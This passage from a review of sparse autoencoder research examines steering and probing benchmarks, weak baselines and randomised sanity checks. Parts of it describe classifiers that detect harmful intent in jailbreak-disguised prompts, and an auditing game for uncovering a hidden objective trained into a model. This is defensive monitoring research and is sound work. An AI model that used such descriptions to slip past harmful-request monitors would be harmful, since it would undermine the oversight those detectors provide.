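where TP is the number of posts with the tag that the latent flags, FP the number it flags that don't have the tag, and FN the number with the tag that it misses. Rare tags tend to get a lower F1 than common ones even if the latent is equally good at recognising them. Jørgensen and Hansen therefore used a calibrated version, which estimates what the F1 would be if every tag were equally common:

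calibrated F1 = 2TP / (2TP + k · FP + FN), with k = [(1 − π₀)/π₀] · [π/(1 − π)]

Here π is the share of posts that have the tag, and π₀ is the share to which the measure adjusts all tags. They set π₀ to 0.001, so the measure penalizes false alarms very heavily. For a tag on 1% of posts, k is about 10, so a false alarm counts as much as ten misses.

Suppose 100 of 10,000 posts have the tag "baseball". One latent flags 90 of them along with 90 other posts, and another flags 50 of them along with 5 others. Their ordinary F1 scores are almost the same (0.643 and 0.645), but their calibrated F1 scores are 0.16 and 0.50. Jørgensen and Hansen say strictness helps because users tag the main topic of a post and leave out side topics. For example, an academic's question about jobs may mention Europe without having the tag "Europe". A strict measure favours a high threshold, which a latent's activation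 only passes if its topic runs through much of the post.

Three filters then drop tags with fewer than 50 posts, drop latents with an output score below 0.001, and keep the 50 best remaining pairs of latent and tag.

To steer, they clamp the latent, which means fixing its value at a chosen strength α, and add back whatever part of the activation the SAE failed to reconstruct. If z is the latent's original value and v its direction, the activation h becomes

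h + (α − z) · v

Clamping adds a direction, but adds less where the latent is already active. Wu and colleagues had also tried clamping and found that it worked worse than plain addition, so clamping is unlikely to explain the better results.

For each pair, Gemma answered 20 AlpacaEval instructions at 20 strengths. Jørgensen and Hansen used 15 of the instructions to choose the strength and the other 5 to score it, then averaged over many such splits. They tuned the whole procedure on layer 32 with seven of the forums, leaving out layer 17 and the other four forums. The layer 17 results are therefore a fair test of whether the method works at a layer they didn't tune it for.

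On several forums, the SAEs scored about as high as LoRA had in AxBench (0.602 and 0.580 on this model), and more than three times as high as the SAEs had scored there. Prompting stayed ahead, which Jørgensen and Hansen find understandable in a model built to follow instructions. The SAEs nearly matched prompting on the concept grade alone, so most of the remaining gap must come from relevance and fluency. In one sample answer, Gemma was steered towards China and answered a question about places to visit in Montgomery, Alabama, with a guide to Beijing. The judge gave it 2 for the concept and 0 for the instruction, and the overall score was 0.

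Jørgensen and Hansen also suspect that the judge sometimes fails to recognize the concept in an answer. They print four answers that received a concept grade of 0 despite a clear connection to the concept, such as a code example with a Spanish comment, produced using a latent for Spain. But three of the four also received a 0 for fluency or relevance, so a higher concept grade wouldn't have changed their overall score.

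### The rebuttal by the same standards

In their title, Jørgensen and Hansen write that SAEs "*can* outperform simple baselines". In the abstract they claim only that SAEs nearly match LoRA, and they acknowledge that prompting is better. The title is accurate if "simple baselines" means methods like DiffMean, which scored 0.322 and 0.158 on this model, but not if it includes prompting, which is the simplest baseline.

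The biggest difference from AxBench is how the concepts are chosen. AxBench draws concepts at random and tests each method on steering towards all of them. Jørgensen and Hansen compare every latent with every tag and keep the 50 pairs that match best, so their steering test excludes tags without a good latent. This is a reasonable way to find out whether well-labelled latents cause what their labels describe, but it doesn't measure how likely an SAE is to have a usable latent for the concept a user needs.

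The minimum of 50 posts per tag also favors the SAE. An SAE learns frequent topics more readily than rare ones, and Jørgensen and Hansen note that the minimum may remove tags the SAE never learned. The minimum seems to matter a lot. Their results with ordinary F1 were poor at first and good later, and they suspect this was because they had raised the minimum from 20 posts to 50.

AxBench's second SAE version also relies on labelled texts, but it has to find a latent for every concept, and it averaged only 0.157 for steering. The rebuttal's freedom to drop concepts could explain much of the difference between that score and its own results. So could the data, because posts by real users may identify a latent's topic better than AxBench's synthetic texts do. Running the Stack Exchange method on every tag in a fixed list would separate the two explanations.

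The LoRA figure isn't a matched comparison either. It comes from AxBench's concepts at layers 20 and 31, whereas the SAEs steered towards Stack Exchange tags at layers 17 and 32. Many of AxBench's concepts are awkward phrases like "terms related to programming errors and error handling", and a tag like "baseball" is surely easier to steer towards. Prompting, the only competing method that Jørgensen and Hansen ran on the new tags, also clearly improved, and they think the simpler labels may be why. If LoRA would also improve on these tags, the SAEs haven't caught up with it.

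They have a partial answer to this. If simpler labels explained all of the improvement, SAEs and prompting should have improved together, but on the concept grade the SAEs closed most of the gap with prompting. That is good evidence that the new latents are better. It would be stronger if the grade didn't stop at 2. When prompting is already close to the maximum, easier concepts help the weaker method more, so the gap shrinks even if the latents are no better.

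One of their criticisms of AxBench appears to be mistaken. They write that AxBench used a single steering strength for all latents, while they picked one for each latent. Wu and colleagues state that they chose the strength independently for every concept. The instructions in their code repository don't make clear which account is correct, but Arad and colleagues and Wang and colleagues, who both followed AxBench's procedure, also chose a strength for each concept.

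The rebuttal's control suggests that AxBench's choice of steering strengths makes little difference. Jørgensen and Hansen steered with 100 random latents, using the latents' published labels, and got scores close to AxBench's. If AxBench had lost much by its choice of strengths, this rerun should have scored well above it. The rebuttal's improvement must come mainly from the choice of latents and labels. New labels aren't the whole explanation, because the latents selected by the rebuttal's method still steered better than random ones when both groups kept their published labels.

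The result may also be specific to Gemma. The other model Jørgensen and Hansen tried was Llama-3.1-8B, which they couldn't steer well using a public set of SAEs for it. They disclose this unfavourable result in an appendix, but readers who see only the title or abstract won't learn about it.

### How strong AxBench's LoRA was

Matching LoRA means less if AxBench's LoRA was weak. *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models*, the November 2026 study in which LoRA scored 0.914 on the smaller Gemma, gives reason to think it was. The conditions differ in several ways, though:

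| | AxBench | *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* |
|---|---|---|
| Judge | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o-mini with the same prompts |
| Scored instructions per concept | 5 | 2 |
| Maximum answer length | 128 tokens | 64 tokens |
| Parts of the model that LoRA changes | one matrix in each of 4 layers | every linear projection in all 26 layers |
| DiffMean, layer 20 | 0.178 | 0.180 |
| LoRA | 0.641 | 0.914 |

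The two evaluations use different kinds of instructions, as well as different numbers of them. AxBench tests every method on everyday requests from AlpacaEval, while the newer study uses held-out instructions for each concept. If these resemble the instructions in the concept's training examples, they make the test easier for a trained method like LoRA. According to the newer study, its scores aren't comparable to the leaderboard's.

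DiffMean's nearly identical score means the new study's test isn't easier for every method, but it may still be easier for methods that already work. DiffMean at layer 20 scored above zero on just 90 of the 500 concepts in that study, so grading good answers more leniently would barely change its score. Prompting would have been a better control because it scores high without any training, but the study doesn't include it.

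The difference of 0.27 is therefore only a rough estimate of how far AxBench's LoRA fell short, but that LoRA was still a weak baseline. It was much smaller, because Wu and colleagues adapted one attention matrix in each of layers 5, 10, 15 and 20, whereas it's common to adapt every linear projection in the model. The difference doesn't show that they tuned their version badly. The new study didn't need elaborate tuning, since it tried four learning rates and the same one was best for all 500 concepts.

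This means that Jørgensen and Hansen's SAEs caught up with a small LoRA on a different set of concepts. The 0.914 is for the 2-billion-parameter model and they used the 9-billion-parameter one, so it doesn't directly measure how far their SAEs would be behind a full LoRA.

The same study suggests that the SAEs' weakness lies in how their directions are trained. It trained one fixed vector per layer on answers that contain the concept, and adding these vectors to every activation, regardless of the input, scored 0.867. Steering with an SAE latent is the same kind of edit at a single layer, but an SAE's directions are trained to reconstruct activations. Using more layers doesn't explain the difference, because DiffMean vectors at every layer reached only 0.207. Better labels and filters can find the most useful directions in an SAE's dictionary, but they can't add one that its training didn't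 produce.

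## How simple baselines get left out or weakened

A baseline can be weak because it is too small, like AxBench's LoRA. Researchers may also leave out an obvious baseline entirely, or run one but train it on poor data, tune it less than their own method, feed it the wrong part of a text, or withhold information that their own method receives. These problems are often easy to fix, and fixing one tends to shrink the new method's lead.

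### No baseline at all

The best-known demonstration of steering included no competing method. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained SAEs on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's medium-sized commercial model. The largest SAE had about 34 million latents, one of which responded most strongly to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge. In May 2024, Anthropic increased this latent's activation and made the resulting chatbot available to the public for 24 hours. When a user asked how to spend $10, it would recommend driving across the bridge and paying the toll.

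*Golden Gate Claude*, Anthropic's announcement of the demonstration, stresses that nobody fine-tuned the model or asked it to play a part. But it doesn't show what a prompt would have done, and a one-sentence instruction would probably have produced a chatbot that talked about the bridge just as much.

Whether the omission matters depends on the claim. Templeton and colleagues used steering to check what a latent represents. If it represents the bridge, increasing its activation should make the model write about the bridge. A prompt can't test that, so they didn't need a prompting baseline for this purpose. The omission matters when steering is considered as a practical tool. Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) describes the earlier experiments as qualitative, and says that examples like the bridge led its researchers to think steering might be promising. From then on, steering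 needed to be compared with prompting. Prompting outperformed steering on AxBench, so it would probably have done well on Claude too.

Sometimes a baseline is missing because nobody has thought of it yet. In an auditing game from 2025, researchers tried to discover an objective that others had deliberately trained into a model. Sam Marks, who worked on the game, counts it among the tasks where SAE techniques at first seemed the best available. Semantic search over the training data, which finds texts by meaning instead of exact words, then proved to be a good baseline. It doesn't use the model's activations, but it requires the training data, which an outside auditor may not have.

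### Poor training data

Marks also worked on a method called SHIFT, which uses SAEs to stop a classifier from relying on an irrelevant cue. The researchers tested it on a linear probe that classifies people as nurses or professors from short biographies. In the training data, all the nurses are women and all the professors are men, so the probe can learn gender instead of profession. Its accuracy is 63% on test data without this pattern. The same kind of probe reaches 93% when trained on balanced data.

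SHIFT finds the SAE latents that affect the classifier most. A person then reviews them and switches off the ones unrelated to profession. After further training on the original biased data, the classifier reached 93% accuracy, as it would if trained on balanced data.

That looks like a gain of 30 points over the biased probe, but there was a simple way to improve the probe's training data. *SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios* reports what happens if one deletes pronouns and gendered titles such as "Mr" from the biographies before training:

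| Classifier | Accuracy on balanced test data |
|---|---|
| Probe trained on biased data | 63% |
| Words deleted, layer 4 | 86.5% |
| SHIFT without further training, layer 4 | 88.5% |
| SHIFT with further training, layer 4 | 93% |
| Words deleted, layer 1 | 93.7% |
| Probe trained on balanced data, layer 4 | 93% |

Deleting words accounts for most of the improvement, but it beats SHIFT only if the probe is moved from layer 4 to layer 1. Users can make that change, but ranking the two methods would require testing SHIFT at other layers too.

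SHIFT itself seems to have worked partly by finding gendered words. Ten of the 55 latents the researchers switched off belong to the embedding, the vector the model looks up for each token before any processing. Switching off only those ten gave 85.6% accuracy, slightly more than the 84% from switching off the other 45. The difference was larger for the group on which the classifier did worst (72.3% against 58.5%).

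The post criticizes the test as too easy but doesn't conclude that SHIFT is a bad method. Word deletion works only when the cue is contained in a short list of words. If a classifier had learned to reward answers that please the reader instead of correct ones, for example, nobody could write such a list. Marks still thinks SHIFT could help with problems like that, but is less confident than before that it will.

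### Less tuning

In a 2025 Google DeepMind study, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues tuned their own method more than the baseline, but the baseline still performed better. They had focused much of their work on sparse autoencoders (SAEs) and wanted to know whether SAEs could do something useful that simpler methods couldn't. They tested this on detecting harmful intent, meaning that the user is asking for something harmful, whether or not the model complies.

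They expected SAEs to have an advantage on unfamiliar prompts. A linear probe on raw activations can use any pattern that separates the training examples, including accidental ones. A probe limited to a few latents should have to rely on the main concepts involved, such as danger or violence, which should still apply when the prompts change.

To test this, they disguised harmful requests with jailbreaks, which are texts designed to make a model answer requests it would normally refuse. They also created harmless prompts that look harmful, for example by asking how many words a dangerous request contains. The two sets of prompts differed as follows:

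| | Training | Unfamiliar test prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks | four, including role play and a machine-generated string of characters | two others |
| Harmless tasks on harmful text | count the words; ignore one numbered instruction | repeat the text in capitals; list synonyms |
| Number of prompts | 4,046 | 3,850 |

The requests also came from different datasets. Another 1,014 prompts resembled the training set and served as an ordinary test. All the probes used layer 20 of the larger Gemma 2 model.

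The linear probe had an AUROC of 1.0 on the training set and the ordinary test set, and 0.999 on the unfamiliar prompts. Single latents couldn't fit even the training set. Probes with about 20 latents were nearly perfect on familiar prompts but distinctly worse on unfamiliar ones, the opposite of what Smith and colleagues had predicted.

They then suspected that the original SAEs had seen too little chat, so they trained new SAEs on conversations, fine-tuned the old ones, reset some latents so that these could learn new concepts, and mixed the probe's prompts into the training data. Fine-tuning on chat closed about half the gap to the linear probe. The other changes made no clear difference.

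Another experiment helps to explain the loss. Smith and colleagues trained a linear probe on the SAE's reconstruction of each activation instead of the activation itself. This lowered the AUROC by only 0.002 on the ordinary test, but by 0.048 on the unfamiliar prompts (0.039 with a fine-tuned SAE). On the unfamiliar prompts, the original probe put about one pair in a thousand in the wrong order, while the probe on reconstructions did so for about fifty. The SAE had lost information that made little difference on the ordinary test but more on unfamiliar prompts.

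The comparison has two limitations. First, the linear probe's AUROC of 0.999 is almost impossible to beat, so the SAEs could at best have tied. Smith and colleagues say they would have been encouraged if the SAEs had come close while working in a different way. Second, the team used the SAEs to find a flaw in the training data, and fixing it helped the probe. By looking at the latents that best separated the two classes, they noticed that only the harmless training prompts contained questions, so a probe could have scored well by detecting question marks. They concede that this slightly favours the probe, but add that Kantamneni and colleagues found similar flaws without SAEs, by looking at the texts that a linear probe scored highest.

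Tuning can also be unequal because one method has fewer options to choose from. Lamsiyah and colleagues discuss CLaS-Bench, a benchmark for steering a model into a chosen language. On this benchmark, a difference-in-means vector scored 84.5 when computed from raw activations at layer 20 and 42.3 when computed from SAE latents at layer 25. The two methods didn't have the same layers to choose from, so Lamsiyah and colleagues don't attribute the gap to the SAE itself. The SAE method may have been the under-tuned one in this case.

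### An unhelpful input format

A classifier has to turn the activations of all the tokens in a text into one decision. It can use only the last token, or it can pool the tokens, for example by taking the highest value or by learning how much weight to give each. This choice can decide which classifier does better in a comparison. If a long message contains one suspicious sentence in the middle, a classifier that uses only the last token may miss it, while one that pools all the tokens will not.

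Lamsiyah and colleagues trace part of a disagreement about SAE classifiers to how activations are pooled across tokens. One study of Gemma reported that SAE classifiers did better than baselines that used only the last token. When Kantamneni and colleagues added baselines that pooled raw activations with learned weights, the SAEs' apparent advantage shrank considerably. Pooling can't fully explain the disagreement, because both studies examined it. Pooling also mattered in Anthropic's study of classifiers for biology-related misuse. According to Smith and colleagues, the SAEs' slight advantage there came from taking each latent's highest value over the text.

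No format works best everywhere. In the harmful-intent study, taking the maximum over all tokens was only slightly better than reading the single token that marks the end of the user's message. Smith and colleagues suspect the model gathers the relevant information at that token. The only way to find the best format for each method is to try several.

The wording of a prompt can change the reported gain. Lamsiyah and colleagues cite an experiment on sentiment classification with the smaller Gemma, where the reported F1 gain was 37.19 points with one prompt template and 2.96 with another. A paper that used only the first template would report a gain more than twelve times as large as one that used only the second. The obvious explanation is that the unmodified model did badly with the first template and had more room to improve, but the experiment doesn't isolate the cause.

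### Less information

A method can also outperform a baseline because it receives more information. LatDefuse, another case in the survey, repairs answers that go wrong when a model reads misleading documents. It adjusts SAE latents to make the correct answer more likely, so it needs the correct answer in advance. This can show that the right adjustment exists, but the method's success rate isn't comparable to that of a system that has to notice and correct the error by itself. A fair baseline would also receive the answer, and could use it to optimise a single vector, added to the raw activations, towards the same correct token. If that repaired as many answers, the SAE would have contributed nothing to the repair.

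Smaller advantages given to the new method are easier to overlook. For example, a researcher might use 100 labelled texts to find the best of 16,000 latents, then compare that latent with a prompt that only names the concept. The prompt should include some of the same texts as examples, and the researcher should use the rest to choose between several wordings.

### A baseline that ought to fail

Researchers compare a method with a strong baseline to find out whether the method is worth using. They also need a baseline that should do badly, to check whether their test can distinguish a good method from a useless one.

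*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a 2009 neuroscience experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The usual analysis found places in its brain that seemed to respond. The researchers had deliberately left out a correction for running many tests at once. At the customary 5% threshold, 1,000 tests on pure noise produce about 50 false discoveries.

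The paper describes similar results in interpretability. In its own example, the researchers replaced all the weights of BERT, an older language model, with random numbers. A probe on the model's activations still predicted better than chance whether film reviews were positive. Even in an untrained network, the activations depend on which words are in the text, so a probe can learn that "awful" goes with bad reviews. The probe's success therefore doesn't show that the network had learned about sentiment.

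The remedy is to run the same method on a randomised copy of the network and see how much better it does on the trained one. If a probe is 90% accurate on the trained model and 75% accurate on the random copy, training accounts for only 15 of the 40 points by which the probe beats guessing. Other controls are narrower. For example, randomising only one block of the network tests whether the result depends on what that block learned.

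Researchers need the control when they make a claim about what the model has learned, but not when they only want to sort film reviews, because 90% accuracy is then equally useful wherever it comes from. Even for claims about what the model has learned, *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes the control as a weak test, because several incompatible explanations of the same network can all do better than random.

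Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, randomised the SAE instead of the model. They trained ordinary SAEs and three handicapped versions on activations from the smaller Gemma and from Llama-3-8B:

- a frozen decoder, in which the latents' directions stay at random values and only the encoder learns
- a frozen encoder, in which random weights determine what each latent responds to, and only the thresholds and the decoder learn
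- a soft-frozen decoder, in which the directions can move, but must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting values.

The most damaging result is that a frozen decoder matched an ordinary SAE when probes used a single latent. With about 225 active latents, both reached an accuracy of 0.70 on tasks such as identifying a person's profession or a text's language. A paper that compared 0.70 only with the 0.5 expected from guessing would credit the SAE's learned directions, which weren't needed to reach that accuracy. Korznikov and colleagues point to the size of the dictionary, since some of its 73,728 latents will match a concept by chance.

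Ordinary SAEs outperformed frozen ones on the other measures. They reproduced 85% of the variance in the activations, compared with 58% for the frozen decoder and 60% for the frozen encoder. Korznikov and colleagues also tested whether editing latents could change one fact about a city, such as its country, without changing others. Ordinary SAEs scored 0.72 to 0.74 on this test, frozen decoders 0.57 to 0.62, and the frozen encoder 0.63.

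The abstract nevertheless says that the baselines match trained SAEs on editing, with scores of 0.73 and 0.72. Only the soft-frozen version did that well, and it is much less random than it sounds. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point can still have a cosine of

√(1 − 0.8²) = 0.6

with a direction at right angles to that starting point. In Gemma's 2,304-dimensional activations, a random direction typically has a cosine of only about 1/√2304, or 0.02, with any particular concept. The soft-frozen SAE can therefore align with a concept about 30 times as closely as a random direction would. Its high scores suggest that SAEs can do well with fairly small adjustments to random directions. They don't show that random directions do equally well.

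Korznikov and colleagues also built artificial activations from 3,200 known directions to test whether SAEs could recover them. In the more realistic version, four SAE designs each reproduced about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7 to 9% of the true directions and the fourth recovered 43%. Good reconstruction is therefore poor evidence that an SAE has found the concepts a model uses. Korznikov and colleagues present their work as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not of SAEs themselves.

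### How common weak baselines are

The most thorough count of weak baselines comes from outside interpretability. McGreivy and Hakim searched for papers that use machine learning to solve fluid equations and compare its speed with a standard numerical solver's. They found 82, of which 76 reported that machine learning did better. They checked whether each of the 76 comparisons followed two rules.

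The first rule is to compare the methods at equal accuracy or equal running time. A standard solver can run much faster at lower precision, so it's unfair to time it at high precision against a less precise machine-learning method. The second rule is to use an efficient solver for the equation in question. Some papers used a solver orders of magnitude slower than the best available. Three mentioned a stronger baseline in the body but reported the result against a weaker one in the abstract.

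Sixty of the 76 papers, or 79%, broke at least one rule. Two more were doubtful, and 14 passed. McGreivy and Hakim generally gave papers the benefit of the doubt. The papers that passed tended to report smaller gains.

McGreivy and Hakim also repeated ten of the weak comparisons with stronger baselines, and the standard solver now won in seven. The most cited paper had reported that its method was up to 1,000 times faster, but the speedup fell to 7 times against the stronger baseline. The method in the second most cited paper went from 24 times faster to 10 times slower. McGreivy and Hakim concentrated on highly cited papers about relatively simple problems, so the ten are not a random sample.

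Reporting bias adds to the effect. McGreivy and Hakim randomly sampled 60 papers on physics-informed neural networks, solvers that researchers in the field know to be slower than standard methods. Only 7 of the 60 mentioned the solvers' relative speed anywhere. By contrast, 61 of the 76 papers that claimed an advantage mentioned it in the abstract.

McGreivy and Hakim show the combined effect in a chart but warn against reading precise numbers from it. Their other figures allow a rough estimate. The 136 papers contain 83 speed comparisons, of which 76 (92%) favour machine learning. If every paper reported its speed, and 70% of the 60 weak comparisons were reversed, as in the repeated experiments, machine learning would win in about 34 of the 136 papers (25%). The 25% figure is very uncertain, because the ten repeated comparisons may not be typical and because the figure depends on how many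 papers on slower solvers are included.

Nobody seems to have published a comparable count for interpretability. Lamsiyah and colleagues' October 2026 survey of 138 SAE studies comes closest. It describes what would count as weak, moderate and strong evidence for different claims. For steering, a few selected successes are weak evidence, an improvement over a baseline is moderate, and strong evidence requires baselines with matched tuning and a check for side effects. But the main text doesn't include counts of the studies that reach each level or have a weak baseline.

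The 79% figure can't simply be applied to interpretability, because choosing a fast solver takes expertise that many machine-learning researchers lack, whereas anyone can write a prompt or delete pronouns. The rules transfer better. Steering has a trade-off like the one between speed and accuracy, because pushing harder towards a concept usually makes the text worse. Two steering methods should therefore be compared at equal fluency or at equal expression of the concept.

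### What equal effort means in practice

Equal data means every method gets the same labelled examples, including those researchers use to choose a latent, a layer or a steering strength. If researchers use one method to clean the data, all the others should get the cleaned version, as in the harmful-intent study. Human judgement also counts, because a person who reads dozens of latents to find the ones about gender could have used that time to write a list of gendered words.

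Equal tuning means trying a similar number of settings for each method. Suppose a method's score varies randomly by about 2 points (one standard deviation) from setting to setting. The best of 20 settings will then be about 3.7 points above the average, while a baseline that gets one attempt gains nothing. Scoring the chosen setting on fresh examples, as AxBench did, removes this lucky gain but not the real improvement from tuning, which the baseline should have had too.

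The number of settings tried is still a crude measure of tuning effort, because a linear probe may need only a few values of one parameter, while a prompt can take any wording. Giving each method the same working time or computation, and reporting how it was used, is often more sensible.

What counts as equal access depends on who the method is for. Someone who can only send messages to a commercial chatbot can't read its activations, so prompting may be the only option. A developer has the weights and the training data, so a study that claims to help developers should include baselines that use both, such as fine-tuning and semantic search.

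McGreivy and Hakim recommend that authors explain in a separate paragraph how they chose their baselines and why the comparison is fair. Authors who don't know which baseline is strongest should say so and ask someone who works with the competing methods.

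## A probing study in which the advantage disappeared

Kantamneni and colleagues set out to extend a promising result for SAEs. They added more datasets and better baselines, and got a negative result. They presented the study in July 2025, at the same conference as AxBench.

### Anthropic's result on one subject

The promising result came from Anthropic in October 2024. In *Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers*, Bricken, Marcus and colleagues asked whether a classifier works better on SAE latents than on raw activations. They used logistic regression, the usual way to train a linear probe, to separate harmful prompts about biological weapons from harmless ones. The training prompts and most of the test sets were synthetic, but one test set consisted of prompts written by people.

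On the synthetic prompts, the latents did about as well as raw activations or slightly better, provided the classifier received each latent's highest value over the prompt. On the human-written prompts, raw activations did slightly better in Claude 3 Sonnet, the larger of the two models tested. The latents had their clearest lead on prompts translated into other languages or written in computer encodings, where their AUROC was 0.96, compared with 0.90 for raw activations.

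Bricken and colleagues asked readers to treat the result like preliminary work shared at a lab meeting, and they called raw activations a strong baseline. All the test sets concerned one subject, and the SAEs had been trained on extra biology text, which improved their results on most of the sets. It was unclear whether an ordinary SAE would have the same advantage on other subjects.

### 113 datasets and two kinds of probe

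To test the probes, Kantamneni and colleagues collected 113 datasets of yes-or-no questions, such as whether a headline had appeared on a front page, whether a place was in Manhattan, whether a tweet was happy, or whether one sentence followed logically from another. The texts ranged from 5 to 1,024 tokens, and the average test set had 1,945 examples.

Most of the experiments used layer 20 of the larger Gemma 2 model and only the activation of the last token. Five kinds of classifier served as baselines on the raw activations:

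- logistic regression
- logistic regression on a few principal components, the directions in which the activations vary most
- nearest neighbours, which copies the labels of the most similar training examples
- XGBoost, which combines many small decision trees
- a small neural network.

Each had ten settings to choose from.

An SAE probe is logistic regression on a few latents. Kantamneni and colleagues chose the 16 or 128 latents whose average values differed most between positive and negative training examples. They did this with SAEs of about 16,000, 131,000 and 1 million latents, which gives six probes per dataset.

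They expected SAE probes to lose under normal conditions, since an SAE discards some of the information in an activation. Their hope was that latents would keep a probe from learning accidental patterns when the data were poor. They tested this in four ways:

| Condition | What changed | Datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | nothing: balanced classes, up to 1,024 training examples | 113 |
| Scarce data | 2 to 1,024 training examples | 113 |
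| Class imbalance | 5% to 95% of examples positive | 113 |
| Wrong labels | up to half of the training labels flipped | 113 |
| Shifted inputs | test texts of a different kind, such as translations | 8 |

### The quiver of arrows

A user who can already train five kinds of probe wants to know what a sixth would add. Kantamneni and colleagues call their test for this the "quiver of arrows", where each method is an arrow. For each dataset, it works as follows:

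1. Train all the baselines, and score each one on validation examples, which are held back from training.
2. Pick the baseline with the best validation score, and record its score on the separate test examples.
3. Add the SAE probes to the set, pick the best method by validation score again, and record its test score.
4. Subtract the first test score from the second.

If P is the set of baselines, S the set of SAE probes and t a method's test AUROC, then

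gain = t(best of P and S on validation) − t(best of P on validation)

The average gain over all the datasets is the benefit of having SAE probes available.

It may seem simpler to skip validation and compare the best test scores directly. An invented example with one baseline and one SAE probe shows what goes wrong:

| Dataset | Baseline, test | SAE probe, test | Better on validation | Gain, chosen by validation | Gain, chosen by test |
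|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.84 | 0.80 | baseline | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.84 | 0.80 | SAE probe | −0.04 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.80 | 0.84 | baseline | 0 | +0.04 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.84 | SAE probe | +0.04 | +0.04 |
| Mean | 0.82 | 0.82 | – | 0 | +0.02 |

The two probes are equally good on average, and choosing by validation score correctly shows no gain. Choosing by test score shows a gain of 0.02, but no user could obtain it, because a user has to pick a probe before seeing how it does on new data. This error always favours the added method, because adding probes to a set can't lower its highest score, even if they guess at random.

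Kantamneni and Engels made this mistake themselves at first. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, a blog post about the study, they recall being excited when SAE probes seemed to win on some very noisy datasets, but they had been taking the highest test score. When they chose by validation score instead, they could no longer reliably tell which probe would do better, and they concluded that the earlier wins were probably luck.

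The quiver method is also biased, because each of the six extra probes adds another chance of a misleadingly high validation score. Kantamneni and colleagues acknowledge that this could hurt the SAEs, but they also compared the best SAE probe directly with the best baseline, and the baselines still did better. A different flaw slightly favors the SAEs, since the researchers looked at test scores when deciding which SAEs and how many latents to use.

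### Results in normal and difficult conditions

Under normal conditions, the procedure picked an SAE probe on 14 of the 113 datasets, and average performance fell slightly. The SAE probes performed worse than their validation results had suggested.

Adding SAE probes brought no meaningful average gain at any of the 20 training-set sizes or 19 class ratios, even when data was scarce or imbalanced. The procedure used them on up to 40 datasets in each condition, but they did no better than the baselines they replaced. This may be because choosing the latents also takes labelled data. With only one positive and one negative example, the latents that differ most reflect every difference between the two texts, and most of those differences are irrelevant.

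The quiver doesn't work when the training labels are wrong, because the validation labels are wrong too. Kantamneni and colleagues therefore compared a single SAE probe with logistic regression, and logistic regression again did better on average.

They made the same comparison on shifted inputs, where the SAE probes often did worse than logistic regression. One task was to recognise the phrase "living room". The best latent had an AUROC of 0.99 on English text but only 0.64 after translation into French, and it didn't activate on the French phrase at all. Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic found the opposite on translated prompts. They used different SAEs and pooled the latents over the whole prompt, and either difference could explain the conflicting results.

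Readable labels did little to repair these probes. Kantamneni and colleagues had OpenAI's o1 model rank eight latents by how relevant their labels seemed, then dropped the lowest-ranked ones. This raised the AUROC on two of three datasets, by 0.024 and 0.052, far less than the shift had reduced it. For "living room", o1 ranked a latent for laboratory equipment last, but that latent had the highest AUROC of the eight on the French text, at 0.648.

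The main results also held on Llama-3.1-8B, where Kantamneni and colleagues repeated every condition except shifted inputs. They then tried eight SAE designs from 2023 and 2024 on the smaller Gemma. Newer designs did slightly better, but the trend wasn't statistically significant.

### Pooling over all tokens

These results did not explain why Bricken and colleagues had found an advantage for SAE probes. The earlier classifiers used the whole prompt, while the new probes used only its last token, so Kantamneni and colleagues gave the SAE probes each latent's highest value across the prompt. SAE probes then won on 19.6% of datasets, up from 2.2%.

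The baseline was still limited to the last token, however. To remove that handicap, they trained a probe with two vectors, q and v:

score = Σ aₜ · (v·hₜ), where the weights aₜ are the softmax of q·hₜ

Here hₜ is the activation of token t. The vector q determines each token's weight, v measures the evidence for the concept at that token, and the softmax makes the weights positive and ensures they sum to 1. The SAE win rate fell to 8.7% when the baselines included this probe and both the SAE methods and the baselines could use either the last token or the whole text.

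These three percentages cover only some of the 113 datasets. Kantamneni and colleagues describe a random sample of 60, but their table of scores lists only 46. The percentages match 1, 9 and 4 datasets out of 46, and no whole number of datasets out of 60 would give any of them. The drop from 19.6% to 8.7% is therefore a difference of five datasets.

The individual scores allow a comparison that doesn't depend on counting wins. These are the averages over the 46 datasets, using the SAE with more active latents:

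| Probe | Mean AUROC |
|---|---|
| SAE latents, last token | 0.919 |
| SAE latents, highest value over all tokens | 0.924 |
| Raw activations, last token | 0.934 |
| Raw activations, learned weights over all tokens | 0.940 |

Although pooled SAE probes won on nine datasets, they were behind the plain last-token baseline on average. Pooling helped on tweets, where the informative word can be anywhere. For happiness, it raised the AUROC from 0.759 to 0.853, about the same as the new baseline's 0.851. But on a test of physical common sense, the pooled SAE probe scored 0.790, below the last-token baseline's 0.885.

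The win rates make SAEs look somewhat worse than they are, because many of the datasets are too easy to reveal differences between the methods. The last-token baseline scored at least 0.99 on 21 of the 46 datasets.

Kantamneni and colleagues suggest that a weak baseline explains Anthropic's result. Bricken and colleagues had pooled raw activations by taking each dimension's highest value across tokens. That suits latents, which are meant to stand for one concept each, but with raw activations it combines numbers from different tokens into a vector that no token had. Kantamneni and colleagues' explanation is plausible, though the table they cite as evidence has no column for this kind of pooling. Bricken and colleagues had also suggested that learned weights might improve both kinds of classifier.

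Gallifant, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability*, reported a larger success for SAEs in detecting jailbreaks, harmful prompts and toxic text in several languages. They summed each latent's values over all tokens, then replaced the sum with 1 if it exceeded 1 and with 0 otherwise. Classifiers trained on these binary values often beat both a word-frequency baseline and a probe on the last token's raw activation. No baseline pooled raw activations over the text, so the SAE classifiers used activations from more tokens than the probe did.

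Kantamneni and colleagues tried the same conversion to ones and zeros, and it made their SAE probes worse. But this wasn't an exact repeat, because they pooled by highest value instead of by sum and used 128 latents instead of the full dictionary. Lamsiyah and colleagues point out that one would have to match the model, data, choice of latents and classifier before attributing the whole disagreement to baselines.

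### Finding flaws in datasets

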